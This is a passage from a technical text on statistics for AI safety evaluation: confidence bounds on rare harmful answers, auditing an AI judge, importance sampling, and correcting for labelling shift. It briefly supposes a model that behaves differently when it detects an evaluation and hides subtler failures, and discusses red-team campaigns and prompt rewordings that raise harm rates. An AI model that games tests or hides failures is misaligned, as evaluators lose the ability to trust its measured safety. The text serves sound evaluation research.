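This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 400 labels the limit is 0.75%, and for the 80 answers above it is 3.7%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

This is a one-sided bound, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate lies above it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n. Evaluators should state which one they use.

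Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent answers without a failure, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would still have only a 22% chance of passing a 3,000-answer test.

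Kaur also argues that critics who dismiss such benchmarks go too far. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of a 1% harm rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but reduces the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3. The benchmark therefore provides useful evidence about fairly common failures but little about rare ones.

The n in these formulas counts independent trials, which published figures can obscure. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer when Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt. From those counts, the share of prompts with a harmful answer lies between 0.33% and 3.09%, but readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers because the card doesn't report how many answers were harmful.

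### Auditing flagged and cleared answers

Since the judge flags only 108 of the 10,000 answers, people can label every flagged answer. Suppose they do, and also label a random 700 of the 9,892 cleared answers. This is stratified sampling with two groups. People confirm that 8 of the flagged answers are harmful, which is 0.08% of all 10,000, and find no harmful answers among the 700.

The standard formula for a stratified estimate would now give 0.08% with no uncertainty, because every flagged answer has a label and the labels on cleared answers are all the same. Under the exact bound, however, up to 3/700, or 0.43%, of the cleared answers could be harmful. Cleared answers make up 98.9% of the total, so missed failures could amount to about 0.42% of all answers. The laboratory can report that between 0.08% and 0.50% of the 10,000 answers are harmful. The upper end is five times the true rate.

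Labelling 808 answers at random, without using the judge, would on average have given about the same upper limit. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the answers the judge cleared, and reviewing flagged answers does not reduce it. The laboratory does gain a firm lower limit and eight actual failures to study, whereas a random sample of 808 would contain no failures nearly half the time.

To show that missed failures make up at most 0.1% of all answers, people would have to label about 3,000 answers the judge cleared and find no failures. Scores finer than pass/fail can help if most missed failures lie just below the judge's threshold. Dobi and colleagues sample each item with a chance proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps every item's chance above zero.

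Methods that rely more heavily on predictions to choose what people label can fail badly here. On the credit card data where the method of Wu and colleagues had only 65% coverage, the two other methods that used predictions to choose what to label had 63% and 82%. Plain PPI and random labelling both had 92%.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is a small group of confident errors. The initial prediction model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the adaptive methods were unlikely to select them. Samples that miss these frauds give an estimate and a standard error that are both too low. A random sample of 2.5% of the transactions, the labelling budget in this test, would contain only about 5.6 frauds on average, which explains why coverage also fell short with random labelling.

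### Assuming a minimum sensitivity

The laboratory can get a tighter limit by assuming a minimum sensitivity for the judge. If the judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers, then 8 confirmed failures imply at most 13 among the 10,000, or 0.13%, at 95% confidence. If it catches at least half, the limit is 25, or 0.25%. Both are well below the 0.50% from the audit alone. But the audit labels provide little support for such an assumption. The judge caught 8 failures and may have missed up to 42, so the labels guarantee a sensitivity of only about 16%.

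To check how many failures the judge catches, the laboratory can write harmful answers, or get a model to produce them, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the judge flags. This takes few cases. If the judge flags all of 14 planted failures, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is at least 80% with 95% confidence, and the lower bound rises to 95% if it flags 60 out of 60.

Planted failures may not be representative of natural ones. Somebody thought of them or knew how to elicit them, and the judge's instructions probably describe them too. Natural failures can be subtler, and a model trying to hide something would produce even subtler ones. Kaur raises a similar concern about positive controls, which are models that evaluators know have a dangerous capability and use to check that their tests can find it. If the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation,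 the control makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

Human audits by Liu and colleagues show that a judge's measured sensitivity can transfer poorly to other experiments, even without planted cases. On the first 320 answers, the judge's sensitivity was 85% (95% interval 73% to 95%), and the 95% interval for its specificity was 97.6% to 100%. An independent rater then labelled 80 answers from other experiments in the same study, such as those where a tool supplied the harmful advice or a system prompt defended against an attack. The rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags but found 20 more misaligned answers that the judge had cleared.

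Liu and colleagues deliberately included hard cases, so the 14 out of 34 does not estimate the judge's sensitivity. They selected ten answers that the judge had cleared, often narrowly, and seven that it had flagged. If we exclude both groups, the judge caught 7 of at least 17 failures, a sensitivity of at most 41%. That is still less than half the sensitivity in the first audit, which used the same judge and definition of misalignment, although this audit had only one rater.

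The first audit would also be far too small for a rare behaviour. Its interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 2.4%, so if the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of answers, false alarms could far outnumber real cases. Dobi and colleagues estimate their AI labeller's error rates on items drawn by the same random design as the main sample, because convenient test sets can give the wrong rates. That removes the doubt about planted cases, but when violations are rare, finding enough of them takes a great many labels.

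### Making rare outputs more frequent

With access to a model's weights, an evaluator can make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers, and sample from that version instead. The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer to a request is the average of

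h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model produce x. Suppose a certain harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. Among 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, each counting 0.001, and the average is 0.0001.

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples.

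The judge's false alarms could inflate that 74%. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 answers would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. However, only 17.9% of requests got a flagged answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the false alarm rate must be much lower than one in 10,000 on most of its answers. With importance sampling, people could also label all 500 answers to a request, which would be impractical with 10,000, but Angell and colleagues don't use this advantage.

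The method shares a weakness with active labelling. If the unsafe version seldom fails in one of the ways the original does, most runs will miss that kind of failure and give an estimate that is too low, with an apparently small error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets still smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, by breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. It found that violations of its statistical assumptions led mainly to overestimates.

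Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every word, search the branches most likely to lead to harm, and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. If the judge is right about those branches, the limit holds with certainty, unlike a confidence interval. It can prove that a model is less safe than its developer says, but not that the model is safe, since the unexplored branches may also be harmful. An upper limit still has to come from ordinary random sampling and the 3/n rule.

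### Rates and worst cases

All the confidence intervals in this section describe a rate under a fixed way of choosing prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts to make the model fail. If one prompt in a million always defeats a model's safeguards, 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly produce no failures. The resulting upper limit of 0.1% will be correct, but an attacker who finds such a prompt will succeed every time.

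Prompts that make a harmful answer much more likely can be easy to find. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

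Angell and colleagues also predict the worst case among new prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm probability above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the other 70% well. But this formula assumes the new prompts are drawn at random from the same source, whereas an attacker searches for harmful ones and learns from each attempt.

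An evaluator can measure how often a particular kind of search for harmful behaviour succeeds. Kaur stresses that the unit is then the whole search campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has therefore run one trial. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 26%.

A failed campaign is stronger evidence of safety when campaigns succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Kaur compares two hypothetical cases. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5. Neither figure gives an upper bound on what a more skilled attacker could do.

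## When the labelled answers do not represent deployment

Random labelling and known labelling probabilities both require the evaluator to control which answers people label. But the labels often come from a crowdwork platform, an earlier project or users who chose to leave a rating, while the evaluator wants to know how often the model gives harmful answers in deployment. The evaluator then has to estimate how the labelled answers differ from the deployed ones and correct for the difference.

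### Covariate shift and selection bias

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems. One is covariate shift, which means that the labelled sample and the target population have different mixes of answers or raters, but a given rater would label a given answer the same way in both. For example, crowdworkers might rate mostly ordinary chats, while the deployed model gets many questions about drugs or self-harm. The raters can differ too. In DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, about 46% of raters were aged 18 to 28 and 65% had a college degree, compared with 25% and 38% in the US census figures the paper uses.

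Selection bias occurs when traits of the answer or the rater affect whether the answer gets labelled. Raters may skip disturbing content, and busy physicians may rate complicated answers less often than medical students do. Quality checks can have the same effect if they mostly exclude people with weaker English. In DICES, a dataset of rated chats, 19 of 123 raters were excluded for failing attention checks. In PRISM, another such dataset, 104 of 1,500 participants completed a background survey but then gave no ratings.

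Both problems can affect the same sample. Suppose half of a model's deployed answers are about sensitive topics. The laboratory shows raters 400 ordinary answers and 200 sensitive ones. The raters label 320 of the ordinary answers but only 80 of the sensitive ones. Covariate shift has reduced the sensitive share from a half to a third, and selection bias has reduced it further to a fifth.

### PPI with the wrong mix

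Suppose the true harmful rate in deployment is again 10%, but the judge catches three quarters of the harmful answers on ordinary topics and only a third of those on sensitive topics.

| | Ordinary | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| People call it harmful | 2% | 18% |
| Judge flags it | 3% | 7% |
| Judge bias (points) | +1 | −11 |
| Share of labelled sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of deployment | 50% | 50% |

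The judge flags 5% of deployed answers as harmful, but the true rate is 10%, so the right correction is +5 points. On the labelled sample, people call 5.2% of answers harmful and the judge flags 3.8%. PPI therefore adds only 1.4 points and estimates 6.4%, which is 3.6 points too low.

Judging more deployed answers doesn't help, because the judge's average already correctly measures how often the judge flags answers. More labels in the same 80/20 mix don't help either. With 400 labels and a pool of 9,600, a typical 95% interval would run from 4.3% to 8.5%, and such intervals would contain the true rate roughly 7% of the time.

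Power tuning makes the estimate worse because it moves the estimate towards the average of the human labels. That average is 5.2%, even further from 10% than the PPI estimate, and PPI++ gives 5.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 7.9% rather than 10% because it assumes constant sensitivity, while this judge's sensitivity depends on the topic.

### Predicting the missing labels, or reweighting the existing ones

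One repair is a regression that predicts the human label from everything the laboratory has recorded about a case, including the judge's score. The laboratory fits it on the labelled answers, applies it to the deployed ones and averages the predictions. This repair depends on the regression being right. In the example, a regression that includes the topic predicts 2% for ordinary answers and 18% for sensitive ones, which averages to 10% in deployment. A regression that includes only the judge's verdict predicts 63% for flagged answers and 2.9% for cleared ones, which averages to 5.9%.

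The other repair is to reweight the labels. Each label gets the weight

(share of such cases in deployment)/(share of such cases in the labelled sample),

which is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for ordinary answers and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for sensitive ones. The weighted average of the human labels is 0.80 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.20 × 2.5 × 18% = 10%.

This weight corrects for both problems at once, and the laboratory can also calculate it in two steps. The density ratio compares deployment with the answers that raters saw. It is 0.50/0.667 = 0.75 for ordinary answers and 0.50/0.333 = 1.5 for sensitive ones. Dividing by the labelling probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 gives 0.94 and 3.75. Sensitive labels again count four times as much as ordinary ones. (Both weights are 1.5 times as large as before because the average now runs over all 600 answers shown, with a zero for each one that nobody labelled.)

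Weighting fails if the weights are wrong. The original PPI paper covers covariate shift, but only when the density ratio is known. In a test on census data, Angelopoulos and colleagues knew the right weights because they had changed the mix of men and women in the unlabelled data. They needed 177 labels to establish a link between age and income, compared with 282 without predictions. In *Towards the Efficient Inference by Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody fully knows this ratio in practice. An evaluator usually has to learn it from data, and free-text answers don't divide into two known groups as the census data did.

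### Why one wrong model does no harm

The doubly robust estimator combines the two repairs. Let m be the regression's prediction for a case and a the weight that the laboratory gives it. The estimate is

(average of m over the deployed answers) + (average of a × (Y − m) over the labelled sample).

The regression gives an initial estimate, and the reweighted labels correct its average error. If m is the judge's score and every weight is 1, this is plain PPI.

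The estimator is right in large samples if either the regression or the weights are right, and the proof is short. Write E_D for an average over deployment and E_L for an average over the population that the labelled answers come from. Let μ be the true average human label for a given kind of case, and let a* be the true weight. By the definition of a*, reweighting turns one average into the other: E_L[a* × f] = E_D[f] for any quantity f whose average for a given kind of case is the same in both populations. As the samples grow, the estimate settles at

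E_D[m] + E_L[a(Y − m)].

If the weights are right, so that a = a*, the second term is E_D[Y] − E_D[m]. Adding the first term cancels E_D[m], however inaccurate the regression is, and leaves E_D[Y], which is θ.

Now suppose the regression is right, so m = μ. Within every kind of case, Y − μ averages zero, so its weighted average is zero even if the weights are wrong. This leaves E_D[μ], which also equals θ.

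If both are wrong, the bias follows from subtracting θ = E_D[μ]:

bias = −E_D[μ − m] + E_L[a(μ − m)] = E_L[(a − a*)(μ − m)].

It is an average of products, with one factor for the error in the weights and one for the error in the regression. In the example, suppose the laboratory uses the judge's raw scores as its predictions, and its weights are 0.75 and 2.0 because its model implies that 60% of deployed answers are ordinary. The bias is

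0.80 × 0.125 × (−1) + 0.20 × (−0.5) × 11 = −1.2 points,

so the estimate is 8.8%. A regression that halved the judge's errors would halve the bias to 0.6 points. Halving the errors in the weights as well would reduce it to 0.3.

### Why the interval needs more

Even if the bias eventually disappears, it can ruin a confidence interval along the way. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the usual interval has correct coverage only if the bias becomes small compared with the standard error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most

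(typical error of the weights) × (typical error of the regression),

where "typical" means the square root of the mean squared error. This product therefore has to shrink faster than 1/√n.

That is much easier than making either model very accurate. Suppose both errors halve each time the number of labels grows sixteenfold, which is slow. Their product then falls to a quarter, as does the standard error, so models whose errors shrink slightly faster than this are good enough.

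If the models stop improving, more labels reduce coverage. A bias of 1.2 points with a standard error of 2 points lowers coverage from 95% to about 91%. With four times as many labels and the same bias, the standard error falls to 1 point and coverage falls to about 78%.

According to the abstract of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, estimates are valid when either the regression or the weighting model is "of sufficient quality", but their theorem requires both models' errors to shrink to zero and the product of those errors to shrink fast enough. If the weights converge to their true values but the regression stays wrong, the estimate is still right in the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a valid interval. When the weights are known exactly, this problem disappears because the product is zero for any regression.

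A laboratory must also avoid fitting the models to the labels it uses for the correction, for the same reason that it must not tune a judge on them. Guerdan and colleagues use cross-fitting. They split the labelled data into five parts, train both models without one part, and compute the correction on that part. They repeat this for each part and average the five estimates.

### Learning the weights from text

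To apply the method to chats, Guerdan and colleagues turn each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compress it to 15 numbers. These numbers and the rater's age, gender, race and education describe the case.

The obvious way to get the weights is to estimate the density ratio and the labelling probability separately and divide one by the other. Small mistakes can then become large ones. If raters label 5% of some kind of answer and the model estimates 2.5%, the weight doubles. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the weights directly, by choosing the function a that minimises a "Riesz loss". In terms of the weights above, it is

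(average of a² over the labelled sample) − 2 × (average of a over the deployed answers).

For the ordinary answers in the example, this means minimising 0.80a² − 2 × 0.50a, which gives a = 0.625. For the sensitive answers, the same method gives a = 2.5. The calculation uses no human verdicts and never divides one estimate by another. The experiments use a small neural network for the minimisation.

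Guerdan and colleagues prompt the AI judge to rate an answer as a person of a certain age, gender, race and education would. The regression uses this "persona" rating as one more input. If persona ratings are biased, the regression can adjust for the bias, and if they are useless, it can give them no weight.

Ying and colleagues explain when such a score adds precision. They study diagnoses that software extracts from medical records, and treat doctors' chart reviews as the true labels. They prove that adding the automated labels never makes the best possible estimator less precise. Any gain comes from the automated labels on patients whose charts nobody reviewed, and it exists only if those labels contain information beyond the recorded characteristics. A judge's scores probably meet this condition, since 15 numbers leave out a lot of a chat.

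### Tests with persona ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets where they could control the covariate shift, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings:

- The synthetic data consist of 2,500 labelled-population cases and 2,500 target cases, with a known formula for everything.
- The PRISM data are 1,000 real conversations, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The labelled population has conversations in which users were asked to raise controversial topics, and the target has conversations without such guidance. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings.
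- The DICES data are 300 real conversations with 25 real human ratings each, on a safety scale from 1 to 4. The labelled population has conversations with a single type of harm, and the target has conversations with several.

In the two datasets of real conversations, the mix of raters also shifted from that of DICES towards that of the US population. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged across all settings. RePPI, from *Predictions as Surrogates*, is a version of PPI that learns how best to use the predictions but assumes random labelling.

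| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Regression only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate models for the weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The combination did far better than its parts. Weighting alone missed the true PRISM average by about 25 points out of 100, while the doubly robust estimator with the Riesz loss missed it by about half a point. A likely reason is that weights that are too small overall shrink the whole average when they multiply the ratings, but distort it much less when they multiply only the regression's errors. The Riesz loss helped most on DICES, where it raised coverage from 32% to 86%. The intervals were wider than those of the other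 PPI methods, but still narrow enough to be useful. On DICES they were 0.09 points wide on a four-point scale, compared with 0.05 for RePPI and 0.03 for PPI++.

Two biases can also cancel by luck. On the synthetic data, some of the simpler methods improved as more ratings went missing, because the remaining sample happened to look more like the target. An evaluator who saw only the final estimates could not notice this.

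On DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, the method's 95% intervals missed the true average 14% of the time. On PRISM and DICES, coverage reached 95% only when the correlation between persona ratings and human ratings was about 0.65 or more. Real judges were well below that. On DICES, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Real judges still gave much better coverage with this method than with RePPI, and several did about as well as simulated persona ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

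That comparison needs care because the simulated persona ratings are human ratings with added noise and bias. They contain information about how a particular person rated a particular answer, which a real judge could not get from the answer and a demographic profile. The theorem also assumes that persona ratings contain no such information.

Each setting had only 40 repetitions, so a method with true coverage of 95% could easily show anything from 88% to 100% in a single setting. Guerdan and colleagues also say they chose a smaller neural network partly because it improved coverage. A laboratory can't choose a network that way in a real evaluation, because measuring coverage requires knowing the true answer. The results are good evidence that correcting for the shift is better than ignoring it, but a 95% interval from this method may not contain the true answer 95% of the time.

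### Which population the estimate describes

When the labelled and unlabelled answers differ, "the harmful rate" can mean several things. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) describes a social media company that labels comments mainly from accounts with many followers. The company may want to know the share of problematic comments on the whole platform, among unlabelled comments, or among labelled ones.

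The three rates can differ widely. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half ordinary and half sensitive, with the same rates of harmful answers as before, 2% and 18%. People label 80% of the ordinary answers and 20% of the sensitive ones. Let π be the chance that an answer gets a label.

| Target | Weight of a label | Ordinary | Sensitive | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1/π | 1.25 | 5 | 10.0% |
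| Unlabelled answers | (1 − π)/π | 0.25 | 4 | 14.8% |
| Labelled answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% |

All three rates are correct answers to different questions. A company that has already removed the harmful comments its staff found should care most about the unlabelled comments, where the remaining harm is. The rate among labelled answers is the easiest to calculate and the least useful for describing a product, so evaluators should state which rate they report.

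For each target, Zou and colleagues start with the weighted average of the human labels. They then take the judge's average over the target population, subtract its average over the labelled answers with the same weights, and add a multiple of this difference to the human average. They tune the multiple as in PPI++, and in large samples the result is never less precise than the weighted labels alone. They point out that PPI belongs to an old family of missing-data methods called augmented inverse-probability weighting, which also includes the doubly robust estimator.

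Their version requires no regression and works however bad the judge is, but it offers little protection against wrong weights. The evaluator must either know the labelling probabilities or estimate them with a model of the right form, such as a logistic regression that includes the right variables. Zou and colleagues suspect that this simpler method may do at least as well as the theoretically best ones when labels are few, but they haven't tested that.

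In their simulations, coverage was close to the intended level whether the predictions were good or pure noise. The conditions were easy, with 50,000 cases and known labelling probabilities between 20% and 80%.

The method also works for quantities other than averages, including the true positive rate of a test. Zou and colleagues demonstrate this on Portuguese wines, using density as a test for whether a wine is red. Each wine had a 20% or 30% chance of being labelled, depending on its quality score. Predictions from a model that used all the recorded features reduced the standard error of the true positive rate from 2.6 to 1.2 percentage points. A laboratory could use the same approach to estimate what share of harmful answers a safety filter catches in deployment.

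### What weighting cannot repair

Some kinds of answer may have no labels. Suppose 5% of deployed answers are in a language that none of the raters read, and the harmful rate among the other 95% is 10%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%, before any sampling error. Weighting cannot narrow this range, because there are no labelled answers in that language to weight. A regression will still produce a prediction for these answers, but only by assuming that they resemble the others. The laboratory should report the wider range or state that its estimate excludes that language.

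A few labels are not much better than none. A common rule of thumb says that weighted labels are worth about

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

equally weighted ones. In the running example, the 400 labels are worth 256. If only 4 of the 400 were on sensitive answers, each would need a weight of 50, and all 400 together would be worth about 16. The estimate would depend almost entirely on those four verdicts. Evaluators sometimes cap large weights to keep the estimate stable, but this brings the bias back. If the laboratory corrected the judge's raw scores with weights capped at 10, it would report 5.6% instead of 10%.

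Missing labels can also have causes that nobody recorded. Suppose raters skip sensitive answers because the content is graphic, but the laboratory records only the topic. The raters label 44% of the harmless sensitive answers and 20% of the harmful ones, which is still 40% overall. People would then call only 9% of the labelled sensitive answers harmful, although the true rate is 18%. Weighting by topic and regression on topic both give an overall rate of 5.5%. Double robustness doesn't help, since the weighting and regression models both rely on the same incomplete description of the answers. The judge's score might capture some of the difference, but not much if the judge also misses the worst answers. Recording which answers raters skipped and having other people label a random sample of them would be more reliable.

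Finally, all of these methods assume that people would label a case the same way in both settings. A crowdworker who sees a single answer out of context may find it harmless, while the user who received it finds it harmful, even if both have the same recorded age and education. Nobody can test this assumption fully without labels from deployment. Ying and colleagues divide it into two parts. The first is that similar cases get similar judge scores in the labelled sample and in deployment, which a laboratory can check because it has judge scores for both. The second, which it can't check, is that people would give the same verdict in both settings on cases with the same description and judge score.

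If it can, the laboratory should have the people whose verdict counts label a random sample of deployed answers, even a modest one. In the example, the 400 reweighted labels give a standard error of about 2 points even with perfect weights. Plain PPI would be just as precise with about 190 labels from a random sample of deployment, without needing a model of who labelled what.

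## When the judge's errors change

Reweighting can correct a labelled sample that has the wrong mix of answers, as long as people would call the same share of each kind of answer harmful in both populations. Under concept shift, this condition fails because the relation between judge score and human label changes, so the old labels no longer show how often a flagged or cleared answer is harmful. This can happen when a provider updates the judge, or when the model under test starts to write harmful answers that the judge misses more often.

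### Two worlds with the same scores

In the running example, people agree with 64% of the judge's flags and find harm in 2.3% of the answers it clears. The laboratory learned this from labels on its old model. It now tests a new model, and the judge again flags 12.5% of the answers. Here are two possible worlds:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Flagged answers that people would call harmful | 64% | 64% |
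| Cleared answers that people would call harmful | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Target rate | 10% | 15% |

A method that uses only the old labels and the new judge scores has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate in both and must be wrong by at least 2.5 points in one of them. Reweighting by judge score gives every label a weight of 1, because the share of flagged answers hasn't changed, and so gives an estimate of 10%. Adding topic or length to the weights changes nothing if those match too. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because its regression and its weights both assume that the old labels still apply. More judge scores would only confirm the 12.5%.

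In statistical terms, such data do not identify the target rate, but new human labels do. Among 100 random answers that the judge clears, people would find about two harmful ones in world A and about eight in world B.

Evaluators sometimes hope to avoid new labels by modelling the judge's bias. A judge that likes long answers, for example, seems to reveal this by choosing long answers too often. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can't settle the matter. In the model they study, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

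(u_a − u_b) + c(x_a − x_b) + k.

Here u is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and k is its bias towards the answer shown first. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. Every probability stays the same. If the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The elaborate answer may be better by 1 with an unbiased judge, or the two may be equally good with a c of 1. (The position bias k is different, because swapping the order of the same two answers reveals it.)

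Software that fits this model still reports a value for c because it assumes in advance that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated. It then counts any part of apparent quality that varies with elaboration as bias. In simulations, this correction helped when the true correlation was low but did harm above a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. In a controlled test where elaboration added no content, the share of the five best answers that five cheap judges identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points with the correction. On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

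More data doesn't help to estimate c. Xu and colleagues took 48 sets of comparisons, shifted c, refitted all the qualities and measured how much worse the model fitted. The loss of fit was zero to four decimal places in every set, even though the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

In a design that does help, the evaluator writes each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and assumes the two are equal in quality. When the judge compares them, u cancels and the result depends only on c and k. With eight such pairs, shifting c lowered the log-likelihood by up to 10.8, which makes the data about 49,000 times less probable. With 40 pairs, it lowered the log-likelihood by up to 172.7. But if people find the elaborate version more useful, the method will count their preference as the judge's bias.

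Xu and colleagues also propose a gate that allows the correction only if the corrected model agrees with a few trusted labels, or anchors, at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With 10 or more anchors, the gate never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions. Those decisions came from only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The gate also blocked many useful corrections, allowing only 34% of them with 10 anchors and 59% with 40.

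### Reusing error rates from another model

Fiedler works out what happens if a laboratory reuses a judge's error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction and those rates differ between models. Let model A have a true rate θ, and let the laboratory correct its score with error rates from model B. In large samples, the estimate for A is wrong by

bias = [θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0]/J,

where Δq1 and Δq0 are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's, and J is Youden's J on model B.

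In World B, for example, the judge catches 8 of every 15 harmful answers, so its sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.53, while its specificity has barely changed. The numerator is −3.75 points. Dividing it by the old J of 0.75 gives an error of −5 points, so the laboratory reports 10% instead of 15%. If J had been 0.20, the same numerator would have produced an error of almost 19 points.

Any method that estimates true rates from flags using shared error rates has to divide by J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator if the evaluator shares labels across models in this way.

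Fiedler's real example compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On 717 biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact better by 4.8 points. The next table shows the estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

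| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw scores rank the wrong model higher. The shared correction more than doubles the error, and its interval still excludes zero. Separate error rates give an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranks the models correctly but overestimates the gap, and both of its intervals miss the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the poor judge. An unlucky draw of labelled questions seems at least as likely, because the labelled third was random and PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this weak.

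Fiedler recommends two diagnostics, both with confidence intervals. J shows whether the judge is good enough for a stable correction. ΔJ, the difference in J between two models, shows whether the same error rates can be used for both. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the two models should not share error rates there.

An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the models were practically tied, at 0.3 points apart, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02. Sharing error rates still gave Qwen a "significant" lead of 8.9 points. ΔJ can even be exactly zero while the bias is large. If the judge in the running example had a sensitivity 5 points higher and a specificity 5 points lower on a new model, J would stay at 0.75, but the laboratory would report 16.7% instead of 10%. Evaluators should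 therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and look hardest at specificity when failures are rare. (Fiedler's checklist includes both rates.)

These checks need human labels on answers from every model, so sharing saves much less. Once a laboratory has a random sample of such labels, it can also use them for PPI++, which doesn't assume that the judge treats the models alike.

### Auditing a shared calibration

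*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) includes a test for whether a shared calibration fails. A policy in this paper is a combination of model, prompt and settings. The evaluator collects trusted labels on some answers from a base policy and fits a curve f that predicts the label from the judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length. The estimate for a new policy is the average of f over its answers.

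Before trusting this estimate, the evaluator labels a random 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers and computes

average of [Y − f(Ŷ)].

This is the transport audit. If the average is clearly different from zero, the curve doesn't apply to that policy, and the evaluator should refit the curve or not report a level for the policy.

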